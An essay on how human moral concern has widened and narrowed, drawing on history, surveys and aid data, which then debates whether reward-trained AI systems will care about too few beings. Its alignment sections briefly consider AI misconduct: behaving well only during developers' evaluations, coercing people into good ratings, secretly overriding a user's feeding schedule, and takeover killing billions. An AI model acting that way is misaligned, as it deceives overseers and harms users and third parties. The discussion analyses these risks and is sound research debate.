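Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of its colonies. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, and Brazil became the last country in the Americas to do so in 1888. Abolition may be the best evidence that moral circles have widened, because slavery had been legal in many societies for thousands of years. But the people who gained their freedom still counted for much less than their owners. Under the 1833 act, Britain paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most of those people also had to keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices".

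The laws of war extended protection to enemies. The first Geneva Convention, in 1864, required armies to care for wounded soldiers from either side. Later conventions added fuller protection for prisoners of war in 1929 and for civilians in enemy hands in 1949. But a government can sign such a treaty for selfish reasons, to get its own wounded soldiers treated by the enemy. The 1949 convention on civilians followed a war that had killed tens of millions of civilians, so it is better evidence of what governments regretted than of how they treated civilians.

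The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822, and banned bull-baiting in 1835. More recently, as Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) note in *Moral expansiveness*, Spain took steps in 2008 to give great apes some basic rights, and New Zealand recognised a river as a legal person in 2012. But while more kinds of animals gained some legal protection over these two centuries, farmers moved billions of animals indoors, into conditions that the politicians of 1822 had not foreseen. The European Union's ban on the barest cages for laying hens took effect only in 2012.

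These dates fit a widening of legal protection, but not Lecky's order. Parliament protected cattle from cruelty eleven years before it voted to free the slaves in its colonies. Familiarity may have mattered more than whether the victim was human, since a member of Parliament on his way to work could see a carter beating a horse, while the plantations were across an ocean.

### Gods, ancestors and the dead

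Gwern objects that such histories include the beings who joined the circle but leave out those who left it, such as gods and the dead. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state and gave their gods land, art and food. Families made offerings to their ancestors, whereas many people today can't name their great-grandparents. Bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that its chaplains and choristers would pray for his soul. Gwern quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, as saying that it now offers two such prayers a year.

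The obvious reply is that people stopped believing in gods and purgatory rather than becoming less caring. C. S. Lewis made a similar point about witches. People who have stopped executing witches are no more humane than before if they would start again on learning that witches were real. Lewis compared them to a man who sets no mousetraps because he thinks his house has no mice.

One way to tell whether people's moral concern has narrowed or only their factual beliefs have changed is to ask how they would act if they still held the old belief. Someone who no longer believes in the god Pan, but would make offerings to him if she did, has changed her mind about what exists and not about how much a god's wishes matter. By this test, much of the decline in concern for gods comes from a loss of belief in them rather than a narrowing of moral concern.

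But the same test rules out some of the apparent widening. If people began to protect animals because they learned how much animals can feel, their factual beliefs changed, but their moral concern may not have. The same is true of anyone who turned against slavery only after learning how slaves lived. A defender of the expanding circle can't consistently count these changes as moral progress while dismissing the loss of concern for gods as a correction of fact.

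Moral concern has both widened and narrowed in ways that changes in factual belief don't fully explain. People already knew in 1864 that wounded enemies feel pain, so if governments adopted the first Geneva Convention out of concern for them, that concern had widened. As an example of narrowing, Gwern points out that most people in nearly every country still believe in some god or spirit, yet seldom let its wishes stop a profitable building project. The fellows of New College know that Wykeham, their founder, existed and what he asked of them. They may doubt that purgatory is real, but they also seem to hold the moral view that a dead man's wishes carry little weight.

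Gwern suggests that "shifting circle" might be a better name than "expanding circle", and argues that the usual story of widening depends on selective examples if it goes back more than about five centuries. That seems right for the very long run. But for living people, the widening of the past 250 years is hard to dismiss, because former slaves and prisoners of war gained protections they could use.

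### Measuring a moral circle

Laws are only indirect evidence of what individuals care about. To measure this more directly, Crimston and colleagues asked people to sort 30 entities, from relatives to coral reefs, into four rings. The inner ring, worth 3 points per entity, is for those whose treatment by others participants feel personally responsible for. The next two rings are worth 2 and 1, and the last, outside the moral boundary, is worth 0, so a person's total can range from 0 to 90.

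In a sample of 117 Americans recruited online, the average was 44. Family and friends ranked highest, followed by other members of the person's own group, people they revered, stigmatised people and outsiders. The animals most capable of feeling came next, then the natural environment, other animals and plants. Villains ranked last, so concern depends on how people have behaved as well as how close they are.

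The total combines how many beings someone cares about with how much they care about each. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner ring and excludes the other 15 scores 45, as does someone who puts 15 in the second ring and 15 in the third. The averages are also unstable, since 119 people from the same website averaged 54 in the next study.

Crimston and colleagues asked people how many Africans, prisoners, chimpanzees or redwood trees a dictator would have to threaten before the respondent would die in their place. People whose scores indicated wider moral circles were more willing to make this hypothetical sacrifice, even after the researchers controlled for empathy, moral values and many other traits, though the remaining relationship was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.16).

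Moral circles also differ between countries. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), which covered 36 countries, found smaller circles where people trusted others less, saw more economic inequality, or felt that the social fabric was breaking down.

### Dividing a thousand dollars in 60 countries

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It used representative samples from 60 countries, totalling 63,788 people, and interviewers reached most of them by telephone in late 2020 and early 2021. Each person imagined dividing $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two equally well-off people, without keeping any of it. Two of the questions paired a stranger from the participant's country with someone close, such as a relative, friend or neighbour, or with someone who shared the participant's religion or ethnicity. A third paired a compatriot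 with someone from anywhere in the world.

Under the formula from the first section, every dollar is worth the same to the recipient, so anyone who cared even slightly more about the insider would give him the whole $1,000. Only about 6% of people always did that. Cappelen and colleagues therefore assume that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. With a common version of this assumption, in which value rises with the logarithm of the money, the best division is

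share for the insider = α / (α + γ)

As before, α is the weight on the insider and γ is the weight on the outsider. If someone gives the insider $630 and the outsider $370, then γ is about 0.59 times α (370/630).

| | Average share for the more distant person | That person's weight relative to the closer one |
|---|---|---|
| China, India and Israel | about 26% | 0.35 |
| All participants | 37% | 0.59 |
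| Ethiopia | 46% | 0.85 |
| An equal split | 50% | 1 |

These weights are rough, because someone may divide money equally out of habit or politeness while caring much more about one recipient. The money was also imaginary, and favouring the stranger cost participants nothing. But people who gave strangers more were more likely to say they had helped a stranger in the past month.

About a quarter of participants always divided the money equally, so impartiality is common, though not typical. Differences between countries accounted for only 8% of the variation between people. Younger people and women were somewhat more impartial almost everywhere. People favoured relatives most, but they also clearly favoured compatriots over foreigners, giving foreigners about 37% of the money.

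In these results, people in higher-income countries were, if anything, slightly less impartial, which contradicts a popular view that people in the rich West are unusually so. Many of the highest levels of sharing were in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, though western Europeans were fairly generous when choosing between a compatriot and a foreigner.

### Does reasoning widen concern?

Singer's explanation begins with a person who has to defend his conduct to the rest of his group. They won't accept "it was good for me", so he needs a reason that doesn't give his own interests special importance. An outsider can then ask why the group's interests matter more than hers. "Because it's our group" has the same weakness as "it was good for me". Singer thinks that people who begin to reason like this are under pressure to continue until their concern covers every being with interests, including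 animals.

Abolitionists asked people to apply a principle they already accepted to someone they had left out. In 1787, for example, the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced medallions of an enslaved man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?"

It is harder to explain why such arguments succeeded when they did. Gwern notes that philosophers had worked on ethics for more than two thousand years, and one of the greatest, Aristotle, defended slavery. People can also make their views consistent without widening their concern, by finding a difference between insiders and outsiders that they consider relevant. A wish to be consistent widens the circle only if people have run out of such differences or are embarrassed to use them.

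The universalism survey tested whether thinking about morality reduces favouritism. Half of the participants had to divide the money in the way they thought morally right, and they gave the insider only 0.6 percentage points less than the other half did. Many people seem to believe that they owe more to their relatives and compatriots. The test is weak, though, because a short prompt may have less effect than sustained argument, and a society's views might take decades to change.

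Education doesn't reliably widen concern either. Graduates were more impartial than other people in rich Western countries, but less so in low- and middle-income ones. If practice in reasoning generally led people to care about everyone, the relationship should be similar in both groups of countries.

### Laws, markets and security

The Iban of Borneo show how quickly behaviour towards outsiders can change, according to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*. In the nineteenth century, they took the heads of people from other groups, partly to cure their own sick or rescue the souls of their dead, but regarded killing one of their own as a crime comparable to incest. Their head-hunting was parochial altruism in the strict sense. Colonial and state governments then banned head-hunting by force. Today many Iban work alongside people from groups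 they once fought and also think of themselves as Malaysians, although violence has occasionally returned.

Force can stop killings without making anyone care about outsiders, but it can also make contact with them safe enough for attitudes to change. In the laboratory, people who cooperated under the threat of fines were somewhat more generous to strangers afterwards.

Markets may also change how people treat strangers. Traders who often deal with people they don't know do better where everyone expects fair treatment, and they may come to value fairness for its own sake. Two projects covering 24 societies, from Siberia to New Guinea, found that people in societies more involved in markets divided money more equally with anonymous partners, even when nobody could punish them for being selfish. Research in Ethiopia found a similar relationship in 57 communities whose members had customary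 ties to their land, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because fair-minded people moved to places with markets.

A third explanation is security. Someone without police, courts or health care has to rely on relatives and friends in an emergency, so it makes sense to put them first. Reliable public institutions reduce that need. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences*, compared this explanation with the rival theory that people avoid outsiders to protect themselves from infectious disease. They used existing data from 122 countries on three measures, including the importance of family ties and how often businesses gave senior jobs to relatives.

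Countries with more effective governments had less favouritism on all three measures, even compared with other countries in the same region. Disease prevalence no longer predicted any of the measures once the analysis controlled for region. This is good evidence against the disease theory, but weaker evidence that effective government reduces favouritism. When Hruschka and Henrich also controlled for each country's main religion, the relationship between effective government and family ties almost disappeared.

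Favouritism might also make governments less effective, since officials who hire their cousins tend to run worse hospitals. Hruschka and Henrich found no sign of this effect between 1996 and 2009. To test whether institutions influence favouritism, they also used death rates among early European settlers, which today's attitudes can't have caused. Settlers built more lasting institutions where more of them survived. But they also brought their religion and family customs, so their survival could have influenced favouritism in other ways.

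These findings seem to conflict with the universalism survey, which found that people in richer countries were not more impartial. The rule of law also did not predict how much people favoured compatriots in the 42-nation cooperation experiment. The measures may capture different things. A man with a pension and health insurance may stop relying on his cousins, and stop finding them jobs, without caring any more about strangers. If so, secure institutions reduce the harm that favouritism does more than they change how strongly people prefer their own group.

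Growing up in a democracy might change how much weight people give to more distant others. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups within the same country and found more impartiality among those who had lived under democracy for more of their lives. But the relationship was statistically significant only after they reversed the answers of nearly 7% of participants, mostly people who had given everything to the more distant person and had probably misunderstood the question.

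### Cousins and the medieval Church

*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) traces some of today's psychological differences to medieval marriage rules. Schulz says in Harvard University's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019) that before the Middle Ages, European families were organised much like those elsewhere. The Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, then began to ban marriages between cousins.

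Cousin marriage keeps property and loyalty within an extended family. If cousins can't marry, each generation has to form ties with other families, and people may come to depend more on neighbours, guilds and towns. Schulz and colleagues argue that over centuries this made people more individualistic and more willing to trust and cooperate with strangers.

Their evidence includes differences between countries with more and less exposure to the Western Church, and the behaviour of diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore parking tickets. According to *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get tickets and less likely to pay them. This is useful evidence of real behaviour, though unpaid tickets may reflect a country's attitude to rules more than its attitude to foreigners.

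The universalism survey partly supports the theory. After adjusting for income, countries with more cousin marriage were less impartial (a correlation of −0.44), and those with more Christians were more impartial (0.55). But without that adjustment, the relationship between impartiality and historically tight kinship was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. Large-scale irrigation, which requires neighbours to cooperate closely, also predicted less impartiality, so the Church is at most part of the explanation.

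Two findings are hard to reconcile with the theory. Rich Western countries don't stand out in the survey, as they should if the medieval Church made the West unusually open to strangers. Hruschka and Henrich also found less favouritism in Protestant countries than in Catholic ones. Both groups had belonged to the same medieval Church, and much of the Protestant north had converted to Christianity later and so spent less time under the Church's marriage rules, so something after the Reformation must account for the gap.

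Even if the theory is correct, the widening of concern it describes was not deliberate, and it had drawbacks. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, points out that close families also provide financial security. A villager with fewer obligations to her cousins can also expect less help from them.

### What rich countries give

Foreign aid is a check on what people say in surveys, because governments spend real money on distant strangers. According to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official figures, its main group of donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income. After inflation, that was 23.1% less than in 2024, the largest fall on record.

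The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall by a further 6.9% in 2026, to 0.23% of national income, which would be the third annual decline in a row. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa is likely to fall by 11.6%, and aid for malaria control could be as much as 60% lower than in 2024. Donor countries could afford to maintain their aid. If they had kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025, aid would have risen by 1.4%.

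Rich countries' foreign aid fell by about a quarter in 2025, and the United States accounted for about 70% of the fall. This doesn't show that public concern for foreigners fell by as much, because a few politicians can change a budget much faster than millions of people change their values. The OECD attributes the cuts to pressure on public finances, higher defence spending and a preference for domestic priorities, among other causes.

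Increases in aid are an equally poor guide to concern. Aid to Ukraine rose from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023, partly because it served the donors' own security. Cappelen and colleagues found no clear relationship between how impartial a country's people were and how much foreign aid it gave.

The low level of aid is more informative than its recent fall. Survey participants gave a foreigner about $375 out of $1,000 when the rest went to a compatriot, but donor governments give about $2.60 of every $1,000 of national income in aid. The figures aren't directly comparable, because governments also have to pay for schools and pensions, and citizens can give privately. Still, the gap suggests that surveys asking people to divide someone else's money greatly overstate what voters will give up for foreigners.

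### Feeling for everyone and protecting everyone

Some psychologists think concern can't widen much further. In *No, You Can't Feel Sorry for Everyone* (Nautilus, 2016), Adam Waytz argues that compassion for every individual on Earth is psychologically impossible because it requires attention and self-control, which people have in limited amounts. He also argues that love of one's own group and hatred of outsiders evolved together and depend on the same brain systems, so that eliminating the hatred might weaken the love.

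Human attention is clearly too limited to extend to everyone. Spending one second thinking about each of the world's eight billion people would take more than 250 years. Someone who felt the full force of every death they read about could do little else.

The claim that caring about outsiders means caring less about insiders is much weaker. The theory that altruism toward insiders evolved together with hostility toward outsiders remains speculative, and donating a kidney to a stranger did not seem to harm donors' closest relationships. Money and time are limited, so what people give to strangers can't also go to their families, but giving it doesn't mean they care less about their families.

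People don't need to feel compassion for each person they protect. A voter who supports a ban on slavery helps protect millions of people without thinking about any of them individually. Waytz thinks people could agree on a universal moral code even though they can't feel for everyone it covers, and he cites the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an earlier attempt.

Supporting such a rule is not always evidence of wide concern. A government may sign a treaty to protect its own soldiers, and a voter may oppose slavery because he thinks it is wrong, without caring much about any particular slave's welfare. In the universalism survey, people who divided money more impartially were more likely to favour helping the poor abroad and accepting immigrants. But giving a stranger half the money rather than nothing was associated with a difference of less than a fifth of a point on a four-point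 scale of political opinion, and in poorer countries there was often no clear relationship.

Rules can protect far more people than anyone feels for, but they depend on people willing to enforce and fund them. A ban on slavery now requires no sacrifice most voters would notice, and courts can punish anyone who breaks it. Foreign aid, by contrast, costs money every year, and nobody can make a country pay. Since 1970, the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, about three times what they are likely to give in 2026.

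## The argument from human parochialism to AI systems

Laws can protect people whom hardly anyone thinks about, and AI developers can give their systems rules that do much the same. But no list of rules covers every situation, and a very capable system might act where nobody can check what it does. In such cases, its behaviour would depend more on whom it cares about. Caring here means valuing someone's welfare for its own sake, which doesn't require feelings.

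The human record gives one reason to expect that such a system would care about too few beings. The argument goes as follows:

1. Crude innate rewards lead people to care about others.
2. The concern people end up with is narrow by default.
3. Training an AI system by reward resembles human learning in whatever way makes human concern narrow.
4. Therefore, an AI system trained by reward will tend to care about fewer beings than its makers intend.

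The conclusion describes only a tendency, so developers might be able to counteract it even if all three premises are true.

### People as evidence

Alignment researcher Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think researchers should study people before inventing solutions on paper. Suppose someone wants to build a mind that cares about a real object, such as a diamond. A design on paper may have no workable version, but some people do care about diamonds, so some process must have made them care. Likewise, some people stop eating meat for the sake of animals, so some process must have made them care about weaker beings.

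A common objection is that people treat each other well because they have roughly equal power, and treat animals much worse. Turner and Pope reply that this is only an analogy, and that nobody understands how human values form well enough to rule out building on the process. Aircraft can lift a ton using the same aerodynamics as birds, although no bird can lift that much.

They also point out that people vary in how much they care about others. Picking the most caring person out of 1,000 takes only about ten halvings of the group, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Picking an American who has given a kidney to a stranger, roughly one in 80,000, takes about 16. Training a neural network involves far more selection. But developers can select only for what they can measure, and a system that merely seemed kind might pass the same tests as a kind one.

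It is also unclear how much of people's good behaviour comes from an innate reward for others' happiness. In the discussion of Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Matthew Barnett argued that people in a well-run society learn that they rarely gain by hurting others, and come to regard this as a moral principle. In his view, most people care about distant strangers but give them little weight when helping would mean a large sacrifice for themselves, their families or their friends.

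Byrnes objected that people don't turn other useful habits into moral principles. For example, using a bookmark is usually a good idea, but nobody feels guilty about not using one in a fragile book. He thinks people have an innate drive to take pride in following the norms of those they admire. Barnett replied that he meant only some habits, perhaps the ones that make others trust us.

This disagreement affects what the first premise implies for AI. If Barnett is right, human decency depends heavily on a society where harming others is a bad strategy, and a system powerful enough to escape punishment might never have learned anything equivalent. If Byrnes is right, developers would need to find the relevant drives and write something like them into the reward function. In either case, people are evidence that rewards can produce concern for the powerless but usually produce little of it.

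### What the rewards leave open

A simple example shows why it matters whether people's concern is narrow because of their rewards or because of how they learn from them.

Suppose a developer trains a system on 1,000 episodes. In each one, an insider, such as one of the system's users, needs help. The system loses 1 point by helping and earns 3, so it gains 2. The developer can't tell whether the system has learned to help only insiders or to help anyone, because both policies score 2,000. The table adds two ways of including outsiders.

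| Training episodes | "Help insiders" | "Help anyone" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with insiders | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The same, plus 100 with outsiders in which helping earns nothing | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| The same, plus 100 with outsiders in which helping earns 3 | 2,000 | 2,200 |

When there are only insiders, the outcome depends on the learner's tendencies, such as what it learned earlier and which concepts come most easily to it. When outsiders appear but helping them earns nothing, a policy of helping anyone loses 100 points, so training favours helping only insiders. Training favours the broader policy when helping outsiders also earns 3 points.

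The middle row is probably closest to ordinary human life, because people seldom hear from distant strangers they have helped.

A learner in that position will become narrower only if it distinguishes outsiders from insiders. Suppose it starts by expecting to gain 2 from helping anyone, each experience moves its expectation 30% of the way towards the actual result, and each unrewarded act of help is a loss of 1. If it keeps a separate estimate for outsiders, that estimate falls from 2 to 1.1, 0.47, 0.03 and then −0.28. After four attempts, it expects to lose by helping outsiders and stops. If it keeps one estimate for everyone and outsiders turn up only now and then, that estimate stays around 1.7, the average gain over all 1,100 episodes, so it goes on helping everyone.

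Rewarding help to outsiders doesn't completely remove the ambiguity either. If all the outsiders in training are human, the rules "help any person", "help any creature that can suffer" and "help anyone during the developers' evaluations" all score 2,200. Developers can widen the range of cases, but they will always leave out some beings and situations.

More training won't necessarily solve this. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes how continued learning fits a system's motives ever more closely to its reward function, including the mistakes in it. A system rewarded for human approval might eventually force people to give it good ratings. So a developer who hopes concern will spread beyond the rewarded cases is relying on the system not to fit its rewards too exactly.

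### Does empathy come free?

Beren Millidge and Byrnes disagree about how far a learner will distinguish its own experiences from other people's. Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argues that some concern for others arises without any special reward for it.

1. The brain builds a model of the world, mostly by learning to predict what it will sense.
2. Nobody can experience the reward of every possible situation, so the brain also learns to estimate how rewarding a new situation would be.
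3. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" have much in common in the brain's model, because storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others, would be wasteful.
4. The estimate for one situation therefore spills over to the other, and her pain seems bad even if all the underlying rewards are selfish.

If this is right, people should care more about those who resemble them, because similar beings have more similar representations. Millidge thinks more capable systems might have broader empathy, although they might also make finer distinctions.

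He doesn't think hostility to outsiders comes from the same process. He cites a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian teenagers, whose brains first responded to suffering on both sides and then suppressed the response to the other side's. On his interpretation, the initial reaction is fairly broad, and people learn to narrow it. That would count against the second premise, at least if "default" means what happens before people learn whom to exclude.

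An AI system might develop similar empathy for people if it represented human experiences in much the same way as its own. Millidge thinks learning from human writing makes this more likely. But a program running in a data centre has no body like ours, which makes it less likely.

Byrnes accepts that the representations overlap. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says that the thought of someone else getting punched in the stomach shares enough with "my stomach is getting punched" to make an observer want to cringe. But he denies that this overlap is enough to produce lasting concern. A child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time because it looks like tofu. After one bite, she will judge feta on its own taste. She will just as easily learn the difference between eating tofu and watching a friend eat it, since only eating it fills her stomach.

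Byrnes made the same objection in a comment on Millidge's essay. If seeing someone else eat chocolate makes the brain predict a reward, the prediction will be wrong every time, and the brain will correct it. But adults have empathy, so something must protect it from correction. Byrnes thinks this is an innate mechanism that recognises when a feeling is about someone else.

In reply, Millidge agreed that people lose some empathy with experience and that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect. He now presents the effect as a starting point, a weak concern for others that developers could find early in training and strengthen with further rewards.

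Another reader pointed out that the spillover could take the wrong form. Seeing someone enjoy chocolate might make a learner want its own chocolate, and if there is only one bar, the two will compete for it.

Byrnes has the stronger argument in this dispute when a learner keeps getting feedback, but his argument is weaker when the spillover is from one person to another. A child gets constant feedback on the difference between eating and watching someone eat, but much less on the difference between two strangers. This may be why people in experiments extended their goodwill from one member of a group to another. Byrnes also assumes that learning never stops. If a developer trains a system only on insiders and stops its learning before release, no later feedback will remove any concern for outsiders that it happens to have.

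### Similar to whom?

A reader of Byrnes's work raised a more specific worry about copying human instincts. People care a lot about other people, less about apes, even less about other mammals and hardly at all about microbes. If the underlying instinct is to be kind to others in proportion to their similarity to oneself, an AI system with that instinct would be kind mainly to other AI systems.

Byrnes doubts that similarity itself matters. Dogs can be friendly to people and goats, who look, sound and smell nothing like dogs. He suggests that people like elephants because of their cute faces and the way they move. He thinks the brainstem contains simple detectors for these features. The face detector seems to respond mainly to three dark blobs arranged in an upside-down triangle. In an AI system, programmers could replace these detectors with an image classifier that responds to whatever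 they choose. They could even make the system find cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

Existing evidence doesn't clearly favour either view. Millidge reports that people's empathy for a species closely follows how recently it shared an ancestor with humans. But close relatives also tend to have more human-like faces, and simple detectors for such faces could produce the same pattern. Byrnes's view more easily explains why some young children value a dog's life as much as a person's.

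If Byrnes is right, it would be technically possible to separate kindness from the beings it normally applies to. He also worries that human social emotions might come as a package, so that removing envy would damage compassion too. They might also develop only through a great many real conversations, which would make training slow and expensive. If developers instead trained AI systems among other AI systems, Byrnes thinks it would be impossible to predict whether they would treat humans as insiders, outsiders or objects.

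### Culture and the widening of concern

Another of Byrnes's readers argued that wide moral concern comes from reasoning and teaching rather than innate instincts. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves without objecting to slavery. Concern for everyone who can suffer came later, when people reasoned about their moral feelings, wrote down their conclusions and taught them until they felt natural. On this view, a language model that has read those conclusions might have better morals than most people. The reader said he would rather be ruled by something with the morality of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, than by a randomly chosen human.

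If culture is what widens moral concern, the second premise describes people before culture has influenced them. A language model is never in that position, because it is trained on text that includes centuries of moral argument, though also centuries of war propaganda.

Byrnes replied that culture needs something innate to work on. People campaign for the poor and for farm animals, but nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. He also thinks people take up the habits and values of those they admire, because their drives make them want to, whereas a language model absorbs whatever helps it predict the text.

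He nevertheless considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they imitate people. He worries that training by reward will influence them more and more, and that a later kind of AI will learn without imitating people at all. The human comparison may therefore be a poor guide to current systems but a better guide to later ones.

### Where the comparison fails

The third premise is the weakest, because AI training differs from human learning in several ways that affect how widely concern spreads.

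Most importantly, developers choose the rewards. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) designed a learning program called Empathic DQN, partly inspired by the golden rule. An ordinary program of this type estimates how much reward each action will bring it. Empathic DQN also estimates how good the situation is for other agents, on the assumption that some things, such as physical harm, are bad for everyone, and then combines the two estimates. This is roughly the spillover that Millidge describes, but the designers built it in deliberately, so it doesn't depend on a mistake that further learning would correct.

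Developers can also leave some human drives out of an AI system. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* recommends including versions of the rewards behind sympathy and the wish for approval, but not the rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. If that works, the system could still neglect outsiders, but it would have less reason to be hostile to them.

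Developers also choose the training cases, and can write a hundred scenarios about foreigners in an afternoon. But they may not, since a company has stronger commercial reasons to reward a system for satisfying paying customers than for considering people who never use it.

An AI system also has no biological relatives, and its reward function need not include a substitute for kinship. The closest equivalent might be other copies of the same model, but a system would favour them only if its training or design gave it a reason to.

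Finally, unlike a newborn, a language model has already learned from human text many ideas about who deserves help before developers train it by reward. In the example with only insiders, this earlier learning would strongly influence whether the system ended up helping only insiders or helping anyone.

These differences make it risky to infer from people's narrow moral concern that AI systems will have it too. But they are not evidence that AI systems will have wide concern, since a system could lack every human reason for favouring its own group and still not care about anyone. Byrnes thinks learning from reward normally produces indifference, and that compassion is what needs explaining.

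### Is human kindness a fluke?

Nate Soares, a researcher known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thinks we shouldn't expect an AI system to have even the narrow kindness that humans have. He gives four reasons in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022).

The first is that kindness was only one way to get the benefits it brought our ancestors. It helped them form alliances, but agents could also do that by building a reputation for honesty, letting others inspect their thoughts, or merging with their allies.

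Human kindness also depends on many details, including how far people adopt others' goals, how long their patience lasts and what kinds of cheating they notice. A mind that differed in these details might not be kind in any sense we would recognise.

His third reason is that empathy may depend on the human brain using the same machinery to understand itself and other people. An AI system might use separate machinery, in which case imagining someone's pain wouldn't affect it the way its own setbacks do.

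The last reason bears most directly on the scope of concern. A system might be kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, then notice that it ignores people who are out of sight. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone or by dropping it. Peter Singer expects the demand for consistent reasons to push people towards wider concern. Soares thinks that small differences in how a system reasons about itself could lead it to drop its kindness instead.

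One critic replied that the contingent history behind human kindness matters less than Soares suggests. Kindness already exists in living people, so researchers could study how it works and reproduce it without copying our DNA or our ancestors' environment. This is a good answer to the claim that kindness couldn't be built on purpose, but it doesn't help much if developers expect kindness to appear by itself.

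Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, disagrees with Soares about how likely slight kindness is. He agrees that broad concern for others doesn't arise automatically. But he measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping weaker beings get what they want, and he thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth. Foreign aid alone is 0.26% of donor countries' national income, or 2,600 times a millionth.

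Such a small share might be enough for human survival. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to make serious trouble from humanity extremely unlikely. If sparing people takes so few resources, a very slight preference for or against their survival could determine whether they survive.

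Christiano argues that humans are our only example of a highly intelligent species, and they turned out to be slightly kind. A long list of accidents that contributed to human kindness doesn't show that kindness is rare, since other minds could become kind through different accidents. AI systems learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for treating people well. A mind with many different preferences could also easily have some kindness among them.

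Christiano does take one counterargument seriously. Evolution stopped shaping people's motives in any detail once they became clever, whereas developers keep training a system as it becomes more capable. If kindness were a real disadvantage in that training, the system would eventually lose it, as "help anyone" loses to "help insiders" in the middle row of the table. Christiano puts the chance that AI taking power from humans would kill billions of people at about 50%.

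Soares answered that people aren't kind in the way Christiano's argument needs. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI system that wanted to preserve humans would have other preferences too, and would probably want to change the humans it preserved in some ways.

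Christiano's argument is persuasive against near-certainty that an AI system would have no kindness at all, because nobody knows enough about possible minds to be that sure. But he is defending much less concern than most developers want. A system could care about its users a million times more than about everyone else and still meet his standard. Soares's reply shows that it matters what a system thinks is good for people, as well as whether it includes them in its scope of concern.

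### How wide should a system's concern be?

The argument assumes that developers want AI systems to have wide moral concern, but concern can be too wide as well as too narrow. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that a system whose concern excluded humans might be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria, and that one whose concern included teddy bears would waste resources that could have helped someone.

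Wide sympathy could also be dangerous without respect for what people want. According to Byrnes, a powerful system that cared only about pleasure and suffering might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. Hardly anyone would want to live this way, even though the system's concern would extend to all of humanity.

Most AI systems also work for someone. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her sell her car. Better bargaining would earn her an extra $500 at the buyer's expense. Hiding a fault in the brakes would also earn her $500 but cost the buyer $5,000 on average in repairs and injuries. If the assistant gives her welfare a weight of 1 and the buyer's a weight of w, it will help her bargain if w is below 1, because 500 is then more than 500w, but it will hide the fault only if w is below 0.1.

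An assistant with a w of 0.5 would therefore bargain for her and disclose the fault, which is roughly what we expect of an honest agent. A completely impartial one would have no reason to bargain for her, and might tell a poorer buyer the lowest price she would accept. Some favouritism towards users is part of the job and needn't mean the system is indifferent to everyone else.

Weights alone would still be risky, because a large enough gain for the user could outweigh any harm to the buyer. A rule against deceiving third parties would apply however large the gain. Developers could combine such rules with a moderate concern for outsiders, which would guide the system in cases the rules don't cover.

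What a system may do about its concern also matters. An assistant that cares about pigs could reasonably give a pig farmer the feeding schedule he asks for, perhaps with a suggestion for improving the pigs' welfare. If it instead secretly changed the schedule for the pigs' benefit, the farmer would have good reason not to trust it with anything else.

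## Whom language models favour, and how training changes it

A developer who wants a system to give the car buyer half as much weight as its user first has to find out how much weight the buyer already gets. Nobody can yet measure this from a language model's internal numbers, so researchers give models choices and questions like those psychologists give people. The answers are harder to interpret than a person's because a model has been trained on descriptions of many of the original experiments, has no money of its own to lose, and may write kindly about pigs without treating them any better when it runs a farm's software.

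### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents on how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution distinguishes the people whose instructions its model Claude should follow from a larger set of people whose interests it should take into account, including third parties to a conversation. It also lists the welfare of non-human beings among the many things Claude should weigh when a request might cause harm.

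The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec require less of a model's motives. The assistant should help users and developers and avoid causing serious harm to anyone else, but it should not act directly for the good of humanity unless instructed to. This protects outsiders mainly by limiting what the assistant may do. The same limits also forbid it from secretly changing a farmer's feeding schedule to benefit the pigs.

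Neither document specifies how many of a stranger's dollars should count for as much as one of the user's. Tests can therefore show whom a model puts first, but not how far it is from its target.

### Agents that favour other agents

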